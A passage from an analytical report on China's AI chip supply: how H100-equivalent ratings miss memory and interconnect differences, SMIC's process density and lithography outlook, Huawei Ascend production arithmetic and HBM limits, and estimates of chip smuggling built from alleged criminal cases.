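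### What rated speed leaves out

H100e treats two chips as identical if they perform the same number of operations, however different their memory. The 950DT and the cheaper 950PR use the same processor dies, so both count as half an H100, although the 950PR has only 40% of the 950DT's memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H100 and H200 also have essentially the same arithmetic speed, but the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, and a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second against 3.35, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) responds to such problems with an index that covers memory and communication between chips as well as raw speed.

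Communication between chips matters because no single chip can train or serve a large model quickly. Nvidia connects 72 chips in one rack, and each can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix connects 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks. On paper, it provides about 310 H100e, compared with 245 for a rack of B300s, even using the 4-bit rating that favours the B300s. Huawei can therefore sell a bigger machine than Nvidia's despite using far weaker chips, and Epoch AI considers large systems arguably the area where Huawei is most competitive.

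This takes more than five times as many processors, each with less than half the link speed, and more optical parts to power and repair. Huawei plans a much larger system, the SuperPoD, which will link 8,192 chips. At that size it can't give every pair of chips a full-speed connection, so distant chips will have to share parts of the network. Huawei advertises how fast each chip can send data into that network, but it has not published how much gets through when all the chips communicate at once. Without that figure, outsiders can add up the SuperPoD's rated compute but can't tell how much of it a demanding training run could use.

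Software can make as much difference as hardware. In one SemiAnalysis test that Epoch cites, the same rack of Nvidia chips generated 1,920 units of text per second per chip with one program for serving models and 9,228 with another. The leading AI companies have spent years refining Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, while Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is far less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

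That handicap may not last. Chinese laboratories short of Nvidia chips have a strong incentive to improve Huawei's software, and in 2026 the delivery company Meituan reported training its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Cunningham found the account technically feasible. Meituan did not disclose how long the run took, how often chips failed or what share of their rated speed they achieved.

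That share, called utilisation, would be the most useful correction to H100e, but the evidence for Ascend chips is thin. According to Cunningham, Huawei reported about 30% utilisation when training its Pangu Ultra model on roughly 6,000 Ascends. He also assumes that failures, restarts and communication delays leave a large cluster making progress only 40% to 75% of the time. Multiplying the two gives 12% to 22.5% of rated speed. Nvidia's clusters also fall well short of their ratings, so a comparison depends on the difference between the two companies' shortfalls.

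Two sources give a rough idea of that difference. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, although it has 80% of the TPP. Rated compute on the 910C would then be worth about three quarters as much as rated compute on the H100. In Cunningham's model, a fivefold gap in raw arithmetic becomes an eightfold to tenfold gap for large training runs, which means that an Ascend uses its rated speed only half to five eighths as well as an Nvidia chip. A discount of a quarter would reduce Huawei's total 2026 output from 880,000 H100e to 660,000, or 2.9% of Nvidia's total, and a discount of a half would reduce it to 440,000, or 1.9%. Both discounts are only illustrations, since one comes from a single laboratory's experience with an older chip and the other from a model.

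Power use varies widely between generations of Huawei chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists a data centre with 81,000 H100e of Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs running on 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e. Worldwide, the chips in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* average about 0.7 kilowatts per H100e. That average covers only the chips, but the rest of the server would have to triple it to match Horinger. Huawei's newer 950DT may have closed much of this gap. Cunningham estimates that it uses about a third as much energy as the 910C to generate the same text, and about as much as Nvidia's best.

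### Chips designed to fit the rules

Export rules have also changed the chips that analysts count. Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule with the A800 and H800, which are versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links between chips. Their arithmetic speed is the same, so each H800 counts as a full H100e. A total of China's compute in H100e therefore doesn't capture this effect of the 2022 rule, even though slower links hinder large training runs.

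The H20, which Nvidia built to comply with the 2023 limits, creates the opposite problem. Nvidia cut its arithmetic performance to less than a sixth of the H200's, making it equivalent to about 0.15 H100e, but left it with 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, more than the H100 has. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 licence requirement. Epoch AI counts these as about 220,000 H100e, which at 0.15 each is roughly 1.5 million chips. Measured by memory bandwidth, those chips are equivalent to around 1.75 million H100s, eight times Epoch AI's count.

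The same split appears in what Chinese buyers got for their money. In 2024 a dollar spent on H20s bought about a third as much rated performance as a dollar spent on H100s, according to Epoch AI's price data, which was a heavy penalty for training. But the H20s cost about $12,000 each ($18 billion for 1.5 million chips), against $28,000 for an H100 that year, so the same dollar bought nearly three times as much memory bandwidth. On paper, this made the H20 a bargain for a company that mainly wanted to run models. Nvidia had reduced the chip's rated performance, which BIS regulated, but kept its memory bandwidth, which was unregulated.

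BIS partly closed that gap in January 2026 by limiting memory bandwidth as well as TPP. The B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of 36,000 and a bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second. Before that, President Trump had declined to approve the B30A, a China-specific version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell design, but McGuire points out that the H200 he approved instead has 20% more memory bandwidth.

As chips improve, it also takes fewer of them to reach a fixed limit in TPP. The November 2026 threshold for remote access equals about 760 H100s but only about 220 B300s, or three of Nvidia's racks. Limits on single chips leave room for new designs. The January ceilings for TPP and bandwidth are each about a third above the H200's ratings, so Nvidia could build a distinctly better chip for China and still apply under the same policy. Continuing to convert licensed sales at the H200's rate would then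 understate China's purchases by up to a quarter.

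## How advanced are the chips China can make, and how many does it make?

SMIC can make chips about as dense as those TSMC introduced several generations ago, without using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography. It is harder to determine how many AI chips China makes than how advanced its technology is, because many of the AI chips Huawei shipped through 2025 contained dies from Taiwan and memory from South Korea.

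### Why node names mislead

Foundries give each generation of their technology, or process node, a name such as "7 nm" or "18A". The numbers once referred to a length on the chip but have become brand names. SMIC's labels, N+1, N+2 and N+3, don't refer to a length. When Huawei put its new Kirin 9030 processor into its Mate 80 phones in late 2025, observers disagreed over whether the chip was 5 nm, 6 nm or an improved 7 nm. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, identified the process in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) as N+3, a refinement of SMIC's 7 nm technology that still fell well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

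Comparing chipmaking processes by a single feature can mislead as badly as comparing them by name. Intel's 18A process is far more advanced than SMIC's N+3, but its finest wires are further apart. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, found that these wires repeat every 36 nanometres on Intel's newest laptop chips, against 32.5 on the Kirin 9030, which SMIC makes with N+3. The wires only connect neighbouring transistors, and Intel can space them more loosely because it delivers power through the back of the chip.

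Transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre, is a better measure because it depends on the whole layout. Ahmad and Wagner calculate it from the areas of two standard circuits, giving 60% of the weight to a simple logic gate and 40% to a larger circuit that stores one bit.

| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | 108 | Several generations old |
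| SMIC N+3 | 113 | SMIC's best in mass production |
| SMIC N+4 | 138 | Projected |
| SMIC N+5 | 164 | Projected |
| TSMC N3P | 224 | Used for Nvidia's Rubin |

The N3P figure comes from Epoch AI, which expects TSMC to keep roughly a twofold advantage through 2030 as both companies move to newer processes.

Transistor density is a poor guide to speed or power consumption. In tests that Ahmad and Wagner compiled, a low-power core in an Apple phone chip did 20% more integer work than the Kirin's fastest core while drawing 1 watt, compared with the Kirin core's 4.5 watts. Some of that difference comes from Apple's circuit design, so the gap overstates how far SMIC lags as a manufacturer.

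Density also doesn't show how much a chip costs to make. SMIC relies on deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, whose wavelength is too long to print such fine lines directly, so it uses a technique called multi-patterning. For the transistors on N+3, it appears to print lines 128 nanometres apart, coat their sides with a thin film and remove the originals, which leaves two lines for each one printed. Repeating this leaves four, 32 nanometres apart. Each extra round adds processing steps and more chances for the layers to be misaligned. TSMC's N6 reaches almost the same density with less multi-patterning, so two foundries can match on density while one pays much more for each working chip.

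### What a teardown can and cannot show

Ahmad and Wagner got their measurements from a teardown, in which a laboratory opens a chip, photographs the circuits and slices through them to examine the layers under an electron microscope. The laboratory can usually identify who made each part and with what process. Markings may also date a part. One phone in their sample held memory that CXMT had packaged in the 45th week of 2025. But a teardown cannot show how many chips a factory makes, what share of them work, or how the company that sold the product obtained a foreign part.

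The most important teardown for the declared lead was of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025. TechInsights opened several samples and found dies from TSMC and older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) limited this finding to "at least some" of the processors. Earlier, in April 2025, SemiAnalysis said in a passage reproduced by TechPowerUp that the US government, TechInsights and others had acquired 910Bs and 910Cs, and that all of them used TSMC dies.

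John Moolenaar (2025), who chairs the House Select Committee on China, concluded in a letter to the Commerce Secretary that the chip came from Taiwan and South Korea, not China. He doubted that China could produce it at scale, "or even at all". The teardowns support his conclusion about the chip's origin better than his doubt about China's ability to make it. Huawei had a large stock of TSMC dies, so chips on sale in 2025 would mostly have contained them even if SMIC had begun making its own.

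Finding only TSMC dies is still some evidence that SMIC didn't supply a large share. If SMIC had supplied half the dies and investigators had picked ten chips at random, the chance of finding only TSMC dies would have been about one in a thousand. But nobody has published how many chips the investigators opened, and they used whichever chips they could get, not a random sample.

### Chinese lithography and imported tools

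The Dutch government has blocked exports of EUV machines to China since 2019 but has been less strict about immersion DUV machines. These print through a film of water to sharpen the image and can reach 7 nm with multi-patterning. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* counts about 180 DUV machines imported between 2021 and 2024. Dutch controls still allow Chinese foundries to buy one 7 nm-capable model, the NXT:1980Di, although a bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, is intended to stop these sales.

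China has now started to make immersion machines itself. Reuters reported in July 2026 that a little-known state-owned company in Shanghai had begun production, and The Information reported that China planned to build about five machines in 2026 and twenty in 2027 (both summarised in TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years*, 2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares the five with ASML's 130 a year. Five is also about a ninth of the roughly 45 DUV machines that China imported each year between 2021 and 2024.

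Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese government project had finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025, built partly from components of older ASML systems. The machine produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. According to TrendForce (2025), the government wanted working chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

The newest claim is more modest and concerns only one component of a lithography machine, the EUV light source. Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up, showed a prototype in October 2026. Li (2026) reported in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that it was three to five years from mass production and had major problems with power and long-term stability. For *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, Jo (2026) interviewed Korean specialists who doubted that China could build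 a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, recalled that an earlier Chinese DUV machine had also caused excitement but, as far as he knew, had never entered mass production. He suspected that such announcements were partly meant to persuade Washington and its allies that the restrictions were pointless.

AI Futures Project tried to replace such impressions with base rates. It took the time ASML or the wider industry had needed for each stage and added it to the date of a comparable starting point in China.

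| Milestone | Starting point in China | Years added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm with domestic DUV | Industrial programme of 2002, or first DUV tool in 2011 | 30 or 27 | 2032–2038 |
| 7 nm with domestic DUV | Prototype in 2025, judged equal to ASML's tools of 2007 | 8 or 11 | 2033–2036 |
| 5 nm with domestic EUV | National plan of 2015, or serious effort from 2021 | 23 | 2038–2044 |
| 5 nm with domestic EUV | Prototype in 2025, judged equal to ASML's tools of 2006–2008 | 12 or 14 | 2037–2039 |

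AI Futures Project's dates rest largely on the history of one company, ASML. Chinese toolmakers know which approaches worked for ASML, employ some of its former staff and have ample state money. But their suppliers are weaker than ASML's were, and Chinese foundries have been reluctant to risk wafers on domestic machines. AI Futures Project doesn't calculate the net effect of these differences, so its dates are better treated as a starting point than a finished forecast.

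The forecasts also differ less than they seem to, because they refer to different events. A prototype that prints one working chip by 2030 would meet the government's goal, but AI Futures Project's milestone is large-scale commercial production. ASML had arguably pre-commercial machines in 2006, thirteen years before any customer used EUV commercially. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* adds that a machine has to be fast as well as precise. The Swiss bank UBS thinks China could produce immersion DUV machines in volume within two to five years but probably won't develop EUV tools within ten.

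Equipment sales are easier to observe than prototypes but harder to interpret. China accounted for 14% of ASML's system sales in the second quarter of 2026, down from 19% in the first. The fall could reflect the controls, a switch to Chinese suppliers, earlier stockpiling or, because this is a share, higher sales elsewhere. Goldman Sachs expected total Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment to keep rising, from about $44 billion in 2026 to $61 billion in 2028. The memory maker YMTC, which once bought about half its equipment from American firms, is moving towards factories with mostly Chinese tools. Chinese lithography is lagging behind the rest of the country's equipment industry.

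### From wafers to working dies

An estimate of chip output multiplies a series of quantities:

**chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip × packaging yield**

The supply of memory then sets a separate ceiling.

A wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, but some of it is wasted at the edge because rectangular dies don't fill a circle. It holds about 80 dies of 665 square millimetres, the size in the 910C, or 143 dies of 400 square millimetres, the size in the Ascend 950.

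Yield falls steeply with size. If defects land at random and any one of them ruins a die, the share of dies that escape is

**Y = exp(−A × D)**

where *A* is the area of the die and *D* the number of defects per unit of area. Doubling the area squares the yield, so a 50% yield becomes 25%.

SMIC doesn't publish *D*. Epoch AI works through an example in which a Kirin phone die of 137 square millimetres yields 70%, which implies 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. Applying the same figure to both Ascend dies gives:

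| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Area of each die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Chips per wafer, at two dies each | 7 | 25 |
| H100e per wafer | about 6 | about 13 |

Huawei probably shrank its dies to get more compute from each wafer. An Ascend 950 is weaker than a 910C on the H100e scale, but a wafer yields more than three times as many 950s, with about twice the total compute. Many 910C dies came from TSMC, whose process was mature enough to make large dies economically, whereas the 950 depends much more on SMIC. The benefit of smaller dies shrinks as a foundry reduces defects. With half as many defects, a wafer of 950s would provide only about 1.6 times the compute of a wafer of 910Cs.

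The formula leaves out the fact that designers can often switch off a faulty part of a die and sell the rest, which raises the number of sellable dies. The comparison also assumes the same defect rate for both dies, although SMIC makes the 950 on a newer process.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated SMIC's capacity for chips of 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. At seven 910Cs per wafer, 60,000 wafers a month would be enough for about 5 million a year before any packaging losses. Patel and colleagues also estimated more than 5 million for 2026, assuming Huawei could find memory for every die.

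Huawei needs far fewer than 60,000 wafers a month. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes about 1.07 million Ascend 950s. At 25 per wafer, and with a fifth of the packages failing, these would take around 4,500 wafers a month, or 7% of SMIC's advanced capacity. Even if yields were a third of those in the table, the share would be under a quarter. Wafers therefore look plentiful, though only some of the 60,000 are made with the N+3 process that the 950 requires.

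However, Moolenaar's letter cites a *Wall Street Journal* report of November 2025 that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity in Huawei's favour, which would be unnecessary if SMIC had wafers to spare. Competition from phone processors may explain the rationing. Under the same assumptions, one wafer makes either seven 910Cs or about 320 phone processors, so without government intervention a foundry has good reason to prefer phone processors.

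Packaging comes next, and a failure here can waste two dies and up to eight stacks of memory. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages work. Packaging gets less attention than lithography because Chinese firms have decades of experience in it.

### How memory limits output

A 910C needs eight stacks of HBM. Patel and colleagues estimated that China had acquired 13 million stacks from abroad, which is enough for about 1.6 million chips. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of those stacks directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the American controls in December 2024 and the compliance deadline.

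The true limit for Huawei was lower, because other companies bought some of the memory and some packages fail. Epoch AI's assumptions make it possible to keep an account of the stock:

| | Millions of stacks |
|---|---|
| Foreign stacks acquired by the end of 2024 | 13.0 |
| Huawei's share, at 80% | 10.4 |
| Used for 300,000 910Bs, at four each | −1.5 |
| Used for 610,000 910Cs, at eight each | −6.1 |
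| Left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 |

Both deductions assume that a fifth of the packages fail. At that failure rate, the remaining 2.8 million memory stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 because it assumes that memory smuggled in during 2025 was used in place of part of the stockpile.

The addition for smuggled memory is the weakest part of the account. Epoch AI inferred the smuggling from unusual jumps in the revenue of two companies that distribute Samsung's products, and converted that money into an amount of memory by assuming a price of $15 a gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative. Patel and colleagues thought in September 2025 that this smuggling route had closed, though they didn't rule out others.

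CXMT had shipped little HBM by then. Patel and colleagues expected it to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They concluded that Huawei's output would fall once the foreign stock ran out.

Huawei partly got around this by reserving HBM for the 950DT version of the Ascend 950. The 950PR probably uses something close to LPDDR, a cheaper, slower memory common in phones, which CXMT already makes in quantity. Patel and colleagues had judged such memory unsuitable for the leading language models or for serving them on a large scale. Huawei dealt with this limitation by aiming the 950PR at the stage in which a model reads a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but needs less bandwidth than writing the reply.

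### Why the published estimates differ

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year (Bloomberg Law, *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025*, 2025). Three months later Patel and colleagues put shipments at 805,000 and said the official number was far off. Epoch AI's later figure is 800,000.

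The estimates may differ partly because they count different things. Kessler spoke of "production capacity", as quoted in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. If he meant chips with dies made in China, his figure would exclude those Huawei assembled from TSMC dies. Patel and colleagues counted finished chips, whether the dies came from SMIC or TSMC. But they also believed that SMIC alone could make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, so they disagree with Kessler about how much SMIC can make, whichever chips he meant.

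The near-agreement between 805,000 and 800,000 is weaker confirmation than two independent estimates would provide. Epoch AI took several of its inputs, including the growth of CXMT's capacity, from SemiAnalysis, the firm that published Patel and colleagues' figures. An error in those shared inputs would affect both sets of estimates.

The range for 2026 is even wider. Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips* summarises Bloomberg reporting that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend series. Officials considering the sale of Nvidia's H200 to China reportedly used a much higher number, "a few million" 910Cs. Moolenaar disputed that number in his letter and asked for the analysis behind it.

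| Estimate by | For | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | 2025 | 200,000 or fewer | "Production capacity" |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | Finished chips, including TSMC dies |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | Finished chips, including TSMC dies |
| Patel and colleagues | 2026 | 250,000–300,000 | 910Cs with CXMT's memory only |
| Huawei's reported plan | 2026 | 600,000 | 910Cs only |
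| Officials, before the H200 decision | 2026 | "A few million" | Capacity for 910Cs |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | All Ascends, with any memory |

The wafer arithmetic gives roughly a few million when memory is left out, so the officials may have been looking at SMIC's potential output of dies. The report doesn't specify whether they were. Each finished processor uses two dies, so Huawei's 1.6 million dies would make only 800,000 processors, and counting each die as a chip would double the total.

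Epoch AI forecasts 1.5 million chips, at least five times as many as Patel and colleagues expected Chinese memory to support. But the two forecasts are close on Chinese HBM, which Epoch AI thinks will go into about 240,000 chips. The rest of Epoch AI's total comes from the 950PR, leftover foreign memory and smuggling.

Epoch AI supports its estimate by noting that Huawei reportedly expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. This support is partly circular, because half of Epoch AI's total, 750,000 950PRs, comes from a report of Huawei's own plans. The estimate for chips with Chinese HBM also depends on assumptions about timing. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches its forecast capacity at the end of each year and that it takes five months to get from starting a memory wafer to finishing an Ascend. Together these assumptions cut the 2026 estimate for chips with Chinese HBM to a quarter of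 what it would otherwise be. Without them, the estimate of how many chips Huawei could make would be around 700,000 higher, and Huawei's compute would be a little over 5% of Nvidia's instead of 3.8%.

### What China can make alone

Epoch AI breaks down the 2026 total by type of memory, which makes it possible to separate Chinese from foreign supply. The last column uses the H100e values from the previous section.

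| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Chinese, probably similar to LPDDR | 750,000 | 375,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 344,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Chips with Chinese memory make up two thirds of the units and 56% of the compute. Their combined compute equals that of about 495,000 Nvidia H100s, or 2.2% of Nvidia's output. The chips that use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) account for only 0.5% of Nvidia's output. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates China's 2026 production at 1–2% of American capacity, which lies between these two figures.

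In 2025, almost all of Huawei's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was foreign, so hardly any Ascend chips that year were entirely Chinese, whichever foundry made their dies.

The dies themselves may also have been mostly foreign. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, while CSIS reported 2 million. Epoch AI says Huawei paid roughly $500 million for the wafers and bought them through another company, Sophgo. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascend chips shipped in 2024, mostly 910Bs, which have one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs, which have two. Allowing for failed packages, these chips needed at most about 2.8 million dies, so TSMC's dies alone could have supplied all of them, which fits what the teardowns found. Huawei also used some dies from SMIC, and Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC stock to last until about mid-2026.

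That makes 2026 the first real test of what SMIC can do, though not of complete self-sufficiency, since SMIC and CXMT both depend heavily on imported machines. A group of Chinese academics and industry executives recently proposed national targets that included only a trial production line for 7 nm chips with all-Chinese equipment. If the targets are met, AI Futures Project expects commercial production with all-Chinese equipment in the early 2030s.

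Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu and other Chinese companies also design AI chips, and they compete with Huawei for the same wafers and memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese AI compute production, so all Chinese designers together would make around 1.1 million H100e in 2026, or nearly 5% of Nvidia's output. Total American output is larger than Nvidia's, because Google and Amazon design their own chips.

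### Huawei's roadmap to 2030

Huawei has published plans for a new Ascend almost every year, with performance doubling in each of the next two generations. (The updated roadmap mentioned earlier is more ambitious, at sevenfold over two generations.)

| Year | Chip | Process | Stacked logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Ascend 950 | N+3 | No |
| 2027 | Ascend 960 | N+3 | No |
| 2028 | Ascend 970 | Probably N+4 | No |
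| 2029 | Ascend 980 | | No |
| 2030 | Ascend 990 | | Yes |

Most of the improvement will have to come from packaging. Epoch AI expects the move from N+3 to N+4 to increase density by only about 20%. To get a fourfold gain by 2028, Huawei would need roughly 3.3 times as much silicon in each package, unless it uses the silicon more efficiently. Larger dies have worse yields, and larger packages contain more parts that can fail.

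Nvidia is also enlarging its packages, and it uses a process twice as dense as Huawei's. Epoch AI says that the Ascend 970 will be the first Huawei chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024, so Huawei would still be about four years behind at the end of 2028. It also says that the gap in 4-bit performance will widen from about 7 times to 17.5 times by 2027. The 17.5 figure matches a comparison of Nvidia's Rubin with the Ascend 950. The ratio should drop to about nine when the Ascend 960, which is twice as fast as the 950, arrives in late 2027, and then rise again with Nvidia's next chip.

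LogicFolding, Huawei's method of stacking layers of circuitry, is meant to overcome SMIC's limits in the longer run. Huawei will try it in phone chips for several years before using it in its Ascend AI chips, again because of yield. On Epoch AI's assumptions, 70% of phone dies work, so about half of two-layer stacks would have two good layers. For dies of 800 square millimetres, 12% work, so between 1% and 2% of stacks would have two good layers. Testing dies before bonding them would avoid much of this waste, and Chinese firms can still import the machines to do this. Heat is a harder problem, because an AI chip consumes hundreds of watts and a phone chip perhaps ten.

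Huawei says that folding will give it the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. It counts the transistors in every layer of the stack but the area of only one layer, then compares the result with the density of a single-layer chip. Ahmad and Wagner calculate that the target is 295 million transistors per square millimetre on their measure. AMD's MI450X, with its layers counted the same way, has 460 million in 2026.

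### Could memory and new factories close the gap?

The best argument against Epoch AI's forecast is the volume of HBM that China could make. Much of the case for rapid Chinese growth comes from Patel and colleagues, who favour tighter controls. They expect CXMT to nearly double its total output to 490,000 wafers a month by 2030, and think it could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half its capacity. CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024. Older machines can replace some restricted ones if they run more slowly, and Japanese suppliers still sell China equipment for the most important step in making HBM.

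Logic production is also spreading. Huawei has spent more than $9 billion on tools for its own factories, whose combined output could exceed SMIC's, according to some reports. Ahmad and Wagner say that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to another foundry, Hua Hong, on government orders, so restrictions aimed only at SMIC will matter less. The 950PR shows that Huawei can also design around a shortage. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall below a million chips in 2026, but Epoch AI now expects it to nearly double.

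Epoch AI accepts much of this. It forecasts that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory to grow from 2.7 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios implies that Nvidia's total compute output will be nearly 200 times what Huawei can produce with Chinese HBM in 2026, and about 100 times in 2028.

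This calculation assumes Huawei keeps pairing its memory with relatively weak processors. It could instead use more computing power per gigabyte of memory, as Nvidia may do to cope with its own memory shortage. That would use more of SMIC's wafers and make the number of working dies per wafer matter more than it does now.

Epoch AI also considered a deliberately generous scenario for 2030, in which China starts 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e that year, or 12–18% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. But Nvidia's output will probably keep growing after 2028. Epoch AI expects it to more than quadruple between 2026 and 2028, and if it did so again by 2030, Huawei would make only 3–4% as much as Nvidia, about the same proportion as in 2026.

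## How many restricted chips are smuggled into China?

Smugglers may have supplied China with almost as much new compute in 2025 as Huawei did. Epoch AI estimates that they brought in 480,000 H100e of restricted chips that year, while Huawei's roughly 800,000 Ascend chips come to about 570,000 H100e at the conversion rates used earlier. The smuggling estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 189,000 to about 1.3 million H100e.

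A chip counts as smuggled here if it needed an American licence, had none and physically entered China.

Nobody keeps a record of smuggled chips, so analysts estimate the number from indirect evidence. They can add up the cases that prosecutors and journalists have found, then estimate how many chips went undetected. They can also count the dealers in China and multiply by what a typical dealer sells. Or they can compare the exporting country's trade records with the importing country's, or a company's purchases with the machines in its data centres.

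### Adding up the alleged cases

Epoch AI's model of April 2026 starts from twelve alleged cases in 2024 and 2025, which it found in indictments and press investigations.

| Case | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| Aperia | about 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Li Ming | about 5,600 | about 5,600 |
| A broker known as Mike | 4,800 | 4,800 |
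| Seven smaller cases | about 8,000 | about 8,000 |
| Epoch AI's total | about 157,000 | about 282,000 |

Epoch AI's total leaves out smuggling attempts known to have failed, however large. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a Florida case in which prosecutors said that 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips reached China and that law enforcement stopped two further shipments of newer chips. Epoch AI counts only the 400 A100s, as 126 H100e.

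The two largest cases account for nine tenths of the compute. One involves Super Micro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw and two other men with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. To convert that sum into a number of chips, Epoch AI assumed that about half were B200s, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

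It is also unclear how much of the $2.5 billion reached China. Prosecutors gave a figure only for April and May 2025, when they say $510 million worth of servers arrived there. They also alleged that the company buying the servers couldn't have stored or used so many, and that most of them went on to China. Epoch AI therefore assumes the true amount is between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, writes that the buyer was reportedly OBON, a firm in Bangkok. Grunewald points out that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. The electricity requirement also makes it unlikely that OBON was running them itself, though it doesn't establish where they went.

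The Megaspeed figure is weaker, because it comes from chips that Nvidia couldn't find when it inspected the company's sites. Epoch AI lets the number that reached China vary from zero to 50,000. It then applies a general discount for inaccurate reporting, with a median accuracy of 80%, and divides by the share of smuggling it thinks has come to light:

**total = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected**

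At the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, the Super Micro case accounts for about 106,000 H100 equivalents and the Megaspeed case for 55,000. The other ten cases bring the sum to 191,000, which falls to 153,000 after the discount for accuracy. If that is a quarter of all smuggling, the total is about 610,000.

Epoch AI's own median from this method is 530,000. Epoch AI runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value for every uncertain input, instead of using the midpoint, and records the spread of the results.

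### Which cases have courts tested?

Court cases cover very little of the 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI ties only one quantity to a plea deal, 1,776 H100s linked to a company called Hao Global, which is less than 1% of the total.

| Case | Defendant or subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | | Plea deal |
| Super Micro | Ting-Wei Sun, contractor | Pleaded guilty to four counts, October 2026 |
| Super Micro | Yih-Shyan Liaw, co-founder | Pleaded not guilty, awaiting trial |
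| Super Micro | Ruei-Tsang Chang, sales manager | Charged, fugitive |
| Super Micro | Shuwei Shao, Chinese electronics executive | Charged December 2026, fugitive |
| Megaspeed | The company | Under criminal investigation, denies smuggling |
| Aperia | Its chief executive | Accused in Singapore, pleaded not guilty |
| Florida | Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li | Prosecutors' allegations as of May 2026 |

The Department of Justice's March statement on the Super Micro case made allegations that remain unproven for most of the defendants. Sun, however, has pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report. His plea establishes that he joined the conspiracy, but not how many chips arrived, since a conspiracy conviction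 doesn't depend on that number. Super Micro itself is not a defendant.

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added Shao to the case and alleged that he had financed purchases for Megaspeed and helped coordinate their shipment to China. *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Shao and Chang are fugitives, so the evidence against them may never be tested at trial.

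### The detection rate

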